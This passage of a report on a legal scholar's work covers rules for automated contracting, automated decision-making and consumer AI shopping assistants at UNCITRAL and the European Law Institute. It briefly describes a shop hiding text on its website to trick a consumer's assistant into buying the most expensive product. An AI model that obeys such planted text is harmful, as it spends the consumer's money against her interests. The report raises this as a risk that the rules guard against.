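Singapore's Court of Appeal had faced this problem in 2020, in a case the working group discussed. A trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange, and the exchange reversed the sales. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake, and held the exchange liable. One judge dissented. Article 8 might help the buyer more in such a case, because it also takes into account what the seller should have known.

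### Objections to the Model Law

One objection in the 2022 report was that attribution worked for automated systems but not for "autonomous" ones, which do more than send messages. The critics wanted a rule that also covered how a system reaches its decisions. Others replied that such systems have no will and so cannot "decide", and that the real difficulty was how to treat the output as an expression of the user's will. This reply is a good answer on attribution, but it mostly leaves the question of will unresolved, since the final text leaves that to national law too.

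Article 8 drew a different objection. Some thought a special rule was unnecessary, and even undesirable if it interfered with national contract law or established trade practice. Others replied that some countries could use it to supplement their existing rules. The compromise was to make the article optional, which respects national law but makes the Model Law less uniform. Two states could enact the Model Law, one with article 8 and one without, and reach opposite results on the 40,000 boxes. Different rules may also apply depending on whether a clerk or a machine adds the two extra zeros.

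No state appears to have enacted the Model Law. An undated Wolters Kluwer blog post, *UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting and the Road to Automated and Autonomous Arbitration*, describes it as still awaiting adoption. This is not yet a sign of failure, because the more than 90 states that have enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce have had nearly thirty years to do so.

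### Equipment, debts and trains at UNIDROIT

At UNIDROIT she was first an expert and then Spain's delegate on the protocol for mining, agricultural and construction equipment, which governments negotiated in March and October 2017 and adopted in 2019. She was later a consultant on UNIDROIT's guidance on enforcing debts, a project that the World Bank had proposed. In her 2023 slides for that project, she recommended holding online auctions for any type of asset and connecting enforcement procedures to the courts' computer systems. The slides set out her contribution on technology, but a working group developed the guidance as a whole. Her European Law Institute biography also names her as chair of the Supervisory Authority for the Rail Protocol, which extends the Cape Town Convention to trains. The authority supervises the international register where lenders record their rights over trains.

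## What has she written and led at the European Law Institute?

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's share of the work is easier to identify at the ELI than at the Commission or UNCITRAL, because the institute names the "reporters" who draft each text. She alone wrote the 2022 principles on automated decisions. She was then one of four final reporters for rules on consumers' AI assistants and one of two for principles on enforcing debts against digital assets, both published in 2025. She and a co-reporter are now drafting contract terms for businesses whose software trades for them.

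### From the Council to the presidency

She reportedly joined the ELI's Council in 2019 and its Executive Committee in 2021. She was certainly on the committee by May 2022, when the institute published her principles. The Council has up to 56 elected members, who choose projects, appoint the teams and approve the results. The Executive Committee has seven members, who represent the institute and carry out its decisions.

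The Council unanimously elected her President on 4 March 2025 for a two-year term, according to the European Law Institute's *2025 ELI Council Elections* (2025). She took over from Pascal Pichonnaz, a professor at the University of Fribourg, at the annual conference in Vienna on 23 September.

In her interview with ELRA, she named three priorities: closer ties with institutions outside Europe, more influence on legislation and market practice, and a membership that covers more legal professions, countries, languages and fields of law. The last addresses a known weakness. Before the 2025 Council elections, the institute appealed for more judges and practising lawyers, and for candidates from regions including the Baltic, France and Ireland. She set no targets in the interview, so it will be hard to judge in 2027 how far she has succeeded.

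### The 2022 principles on automated decisions

She wrote *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) alone. The European Law Institute published it as an "Innovation Paper", a format for new ideas that the paper describes as usually shorter than a full project and possibly more tentative. Other members gave input, and the Institute's Council adopted it.

She defines automated decision-making (ADM) as a computational process that takes in data and produces outputs to pursue set objectives. The outputs range from film recommendations to decisions to dismiss workers. In 2022, the EU's existing and proposed rules on such systems were scattered, each with its own scope and vocabulary. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricted some fully automated decisions about individuals, separate laws and proposals dealt with online platforms and their workers, and the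 proposed AI Act covered only AI. These rules might not have helped a company that lost a contract because another firm's software had ranked its bid last.

Her twelve principles are meant to fill such gaps. They are addressed mainly to the "operator", which she defines by control and benefit, as the 2019 liability report did. Public authorities can be operators, but someone using a system for purely private purposes is not one.

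| Function | Principles | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness and recognition | 1, 2, 11 | The system must follow the law that applies to an equivalent human decision. Its decisions are not invalid merely because they are automated. The operator must also consider the wider effects on society. |
| Attribution and risk | 3, 7 | The decision counts as the operator's, and the operator bears the risk of harm. |
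| Disclosure and reasons | 4, 5, 6 | People must be told that a machine is deciding. The operator must be able to trace a decision and give reasons for it. |
| Human oversight and review | 8, 9, 10 | People need a human route for exercising their rights. The operator supervises the system and offers review of significant decisions. |

Principle 12 makes the strictness of all the others depend on the risk.

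The first two principles complement each other. One of her examples is software that empties a debtor's bank account as soon as a court issues an enforcement order. The debtor may have a right to challenge the order, so under principle 1 the software must wait until the deadline for a challenge has passed. Once the system complies with the law, principle 2 prevents its decisions from being challenged solely because a machine made them. Legislators then do not have to authorise each new use of automation separately.

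She also distinguishes traceability from transparency. A tax authority is transparent if it publishes the criteria its software uses to flag possible fraud. If a group of foreign residents claims that the software discriminates against them, the authority also has to reconstruct how the software reached each disputed decision. She does not expect operators to do this for every output, since the cost would cancel out much of the benefit of automation.

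In oversight, the operator supervises the whole system on its own initiative, while review begins when someone asks for a person to look at a particular decision. Software that assigns classrooms at a business school needs only an occasional check, but a recruitment system that learns from past hires needs regular supervision because it may repeat past discrimination.

### A refused loan

She gives the example of a bank whose app accepts or refuses loan requests without involving staff. Applicants may not realise this, so principle 4 requires the bank to tell them. If the app relies on an automated credit score, the bank must disclose that too. In a related ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on it.

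The other principles can be tested by adding invented details. A baker applies for €30,000 to replace her oven. The app refuses within seconds, because a credit bureau's file still shows a €2,000 debt that she paid off a year ago. The bank licenses the software from another company.

Under principle 3 the refusal is the bank's decision, so the bank cannot send the applicant to the software company or the credit bureau. If the bank proves that inaccurate data caused a mistake despite its own care, the decision could be void or the bank could be excused from liability, but the decision would still be the bank's. This defence matters more if the app mistakenly grants a loan of €300,000, because the bank would be a party to that loan unless it could prove an excusable error.

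Suppose the old oven fails and the baker loses €4,000 in orders while she looks for another lender. Under Principle 7, the bank bears the risk of this harm because it controls the system, profits from it and is best placed to prevent errors. But the bank does not automatically owe the baker €4,000, because Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell leaves the conditions of liability to other rules. She follows a 2020 proposal by the European Parliament that would have reserved strict liability for high-risk systems and made fault the usual basis for the rest. The result could therefore depend on whether the bank was careless to trust an outdated file. Banks are also generally free to refuse a loan, which would make the baker's claim harder to win.

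Principle 10, on human review, gives her a better chance of getting her oven. A member of staff could look at her proof of payment and reconsider the application. The principle covers "selected significant decisions", judged by their legal effects, whether they can be reversed and how seriously they affect the person. A decision on a business loan probably qualifies, but a refusal to let someone pay for a €200 phone in instalments may not.

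The GDPR already gives individuals a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. The "affected person" in her principles can also be a company, so the principles would help the baker even if the bakery were the applicant. But where no law requires review, the operator chooses which decisions to review and on what conditions. She also sets no deadline, so a bank's review could come too late to save the bakery. The draft directive on platform work, which she cites, gave platforms a week to reply.

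### Reception of the principles

Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, praised the principles in *The Law of Artificial Intelligence and the Protection of Fundamental Rights*, calling them "a major milestone". He found them more focused and practical than the Universal Guidelines for AI, an earlier set he had helped to draft, and thought they filled gaps in the GDPR and the EU's platform rules.

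Rotenberg was most interested in traceability and reasons. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice, ruling on the screening of airline passengers' records, warned that opaque AI might make it impossible to know why a program had flagged someone, which would prevent that person from challenging the result effectively. Rotenberg saw her principles as an answer to this problem.

At the launch, Rotenberg added that the principles might sometimes require a ban on certain uses of AI, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the ELI Innovation Paper on Guiding Principles* (2022). This follows from her text, because if a bank has to give reasons and nobody can explain its model, it cannot lawfully use the model for that purpose. However, Rotenberg was not a detached reviewer, since he had spoken at the launch and later sat on the advisory committee for the ELI's rules on digital assistants.

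A few months after she published the principles, UNCITRAL delegates found that the same definition of "operator" worked less well for contracts, partly because of online marketplaces. They were not reviewing her paper, but she partly anticipates the problem by saying that contracts can help to identify the operator. However, someone refused by an automated system usually can't see those contracts.

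### Rules for digital assistants

The ELI's next project began in March 2022 and narrowed the subject to consumer contracts. The slides in Twigg-Flesner (2023), *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law*, show that it took its definition of ADM from her paper. Christian Twigg-Flesner, a professor at Warwick, was one of her co-reporters.

The team first examined whether existing EU consumer law was suitable for software that shops on people's behalf. The European Law Institute's *ELI Provides Framework on the Use of Automated Decision Making* (2023) summarises the team's interim report of December 2023. The team concluded that the directives it examined were almost ready for such software, needing mostly minor adjustments and a few new provisions. It also set out eight principles, including one on protecting these software assistants from manipulation. For instance, a shop might hide text on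 its website that tricks an assistant into choosing the most expensive product.

The ELI's members adopted the full rules, the Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts, on 15 April 2025. They have 25 articles in five chapters, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The final reporters were Twigg-Flesner, Christoph Busch, Marie Jull Sørensen and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell. Twigg-Flesner was the "person-with-the-file", which suggests that he coordinated the drafting.

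Sørensen explained the main provisions at a launch event, which the ELI summarised in *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). The rules distinguish between two contracts. In the first, a consumer obtains an assistant from a supplier, perhaps as part of a product such as a fridge. In the second, the consumer buys something from a business with the assistant's help.

If a consumer asks an assistant to keep her kitchen stocked with coffee, Article 6 gives her control over what it buys. The supplier must design the assistant so that she confirms purchases or can object to them, or else let her opt out entirely. Articles 12 and 15, on the supplier's loyalty, cover conflicts of interest, which could arise if a coffee roaster pays the supplier a commission. They also require the supplier to warn her if it learns that a seller is a problem.

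The assistant's purchases normally count as hers, but Article 22 makes an exception if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. She is probably bound if it buys an €18 bag of coffee from a brand she dislikes, but probably not if it buys a €900 espresso machine.

The shop that sold the machine then has a problem, especially if the order looked normal. Unlike article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, article 22 as Sørensen described it depends on how the assistant behaved, not on what the seller knew. The shop might seek compensation from the supplier, because the last chapter of the rules covers suppliers' liability to third parties.

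Sophia Tang, a professor at Wuhan University, raised this point at the same event. She worried that the rules could be unfair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably, and also that they might place too much liability on suppliers and discourage innovation. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict, because if the consumer does not pay for the espresso machine, the shop or the supplier must bear the loss. The supplier is usually the better choice, since it can test the assistant and spread the cost over many customers.

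Tang also asked whether the rules treat assistants as tools, as the ELI says, since some provisions resemble the law of agency, under which one person acts for another. The label matters less than the result, because a consumer can be free of an unauthorised purchase even if the assistant has no legal status of its own.

The more important criticism came from Dirk Staudenmayer, a senior official in the Commission's justice department who was in a position to promote the new rules. In 2022 he said her principles would be useful to legislators. In 2025 he praised the new rules for adding legal certainty but warned that some went too far and could hold back innovation by imposing rigid obligations. She, by contrast, presents private-law rules of this kind as a catalyst for business. The reporters had tried to limit the burden by scaling the obligations to the size of the business.

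### Enforcement against digital assets

Her work on enforcing debts led to another ELI text in 2025. She wrote the Principles and Guidance for Enforcement Against Digital Assets with Jos Uitdehaag, first vice-president of the UIHJ, the international association of judicial officers, who carry out court orders. Sjef van Erp was a co-reporter until September 2022. The ELI Council approved the text unanimously at its meeting of 3–4 March 2025 (UIHJ, 2025), and ELI's members approved it in May. Its ten principles are for courts, lawmakers and enforcement officers who have to deal with assets such as bitcoin. The UIHJ's description of the text as "groundbreaking" is not independent, since Uitdehaag is one of its leaders. His involvement did bring in the profession that would have to seize these assets.

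### Model terms for businesses

At the 2025 launch event, participants asked whether the digital-assistant rules could also serve as contract terms, and Sørensen was open to the idea. The ELI has since begun a project with UNCITRAL to write such terms. The ELI planned to run the project from December 2025 to November 2026, but the project page, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, now gives March 2027 as the end date.

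Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner drafted *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026). A seventh draft, dated 28 May 2026, is public, and they note in it that the ELI's governing bodies had not yet approved it. The draft covers contracts between businesses, and consumer terms may come later. Its premise is that legislatures may take years to enact UNCITRAL's Model Law or the ELI's rules, but two firms can adopt similar rules by contract now.

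The firms would first agree which automated systems each may use. The draft then carries over the Model Law's rules on recognition and attribution, so each firm is bound by what its own system does. There are possible exceptions for an "unexpected outcome", and which of the draft's three definitions of that phrase is chosen can determine who pays.

The warehouse in the previous section, which ordered 40,000 boxes of bearings instead of 400 because of a broken sensor, shows why. The first definition refers to limits in the contract, so the order is clearly unexpected if the contract caps orders at 1,000 boxes. The second depends on what the parties could reasonably expect, so the warehouse's past orders would matter. The third refers to the parameters or objectives that the user gave its own system. If the warehouse had only told its software to refill empty shelves, the supplier could argue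 that the software did exactly that, and the warehouse might owe €480,000.

The consequences also vary. In one version, the warehouse is not bound by an unexpected order. In another, it must notify the supplier promptly or remain bound. A third lets it object, but the order is dropped only if both firms agree, so the supplier could refuse. A fourth also lets the warehouse keep the order if it wants to. If the price of bearings had just risen, it could take all 40,000 boxes at the old price, which seems generous to the firm whose sensor failed.

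Two large companies can negotiate these choices. On an online marketplace, the operator would probably write them into its standard terms, and a small seller would have to accept them or leave. Her 2006 book on closed marketplaces is about this problem. The terms also bind only those who agree to them.

### Use by lawmakers, courts and companies

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell says that ELI texts show their influence when people implement them. So far there is more evidence of interest than of implementation. In *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* (2025), Twigg-Flesner proposed the digital-assistant rules as a template for UK consumer law, but he had helped write them. It is unclear whether any court has relied on her ELI texts or any company has adopted the draft terms.

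The Commission was an official observer of the European Law Institute (ELI) project on digital assistants, according to the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission called for experts to help it write model terms and guidance for AI-driven contracts. That is nearly the same task as the ELI's project with UNCITRAL. The Commission could draw on the ELI draft or produce a competing set of terms.

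The European Commission's largest recent proposal on consumer law is the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November. It would turn the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices into a regulation and add nearly twenty obligations on digital fairness, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal targets practices such as dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make.

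Before the proposal appeared, CERRE, a Brussels think tank, had seen the act as an opportunity to deal with AI agents. It pointed out that EU law protected consumers from dark patterns but gave no such protection to the agents acting for them, and had few rules on who pays when an agent buys the wrong product. The ELI had addressed the first gap in its 2023 report and the second in article 22.

It is unclear whether the Commission's drafters used either text. On the day the proposal was published, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, left open whether it would protect consumers well in relation to AI agents. A companion proposal would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which governs what traders must tell consumers before a sale. Some of the ELI's recommendations may fit more naturally there, since its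 2023 principles cover the same duties. The European Parliament and the Council can still amend both proposals.
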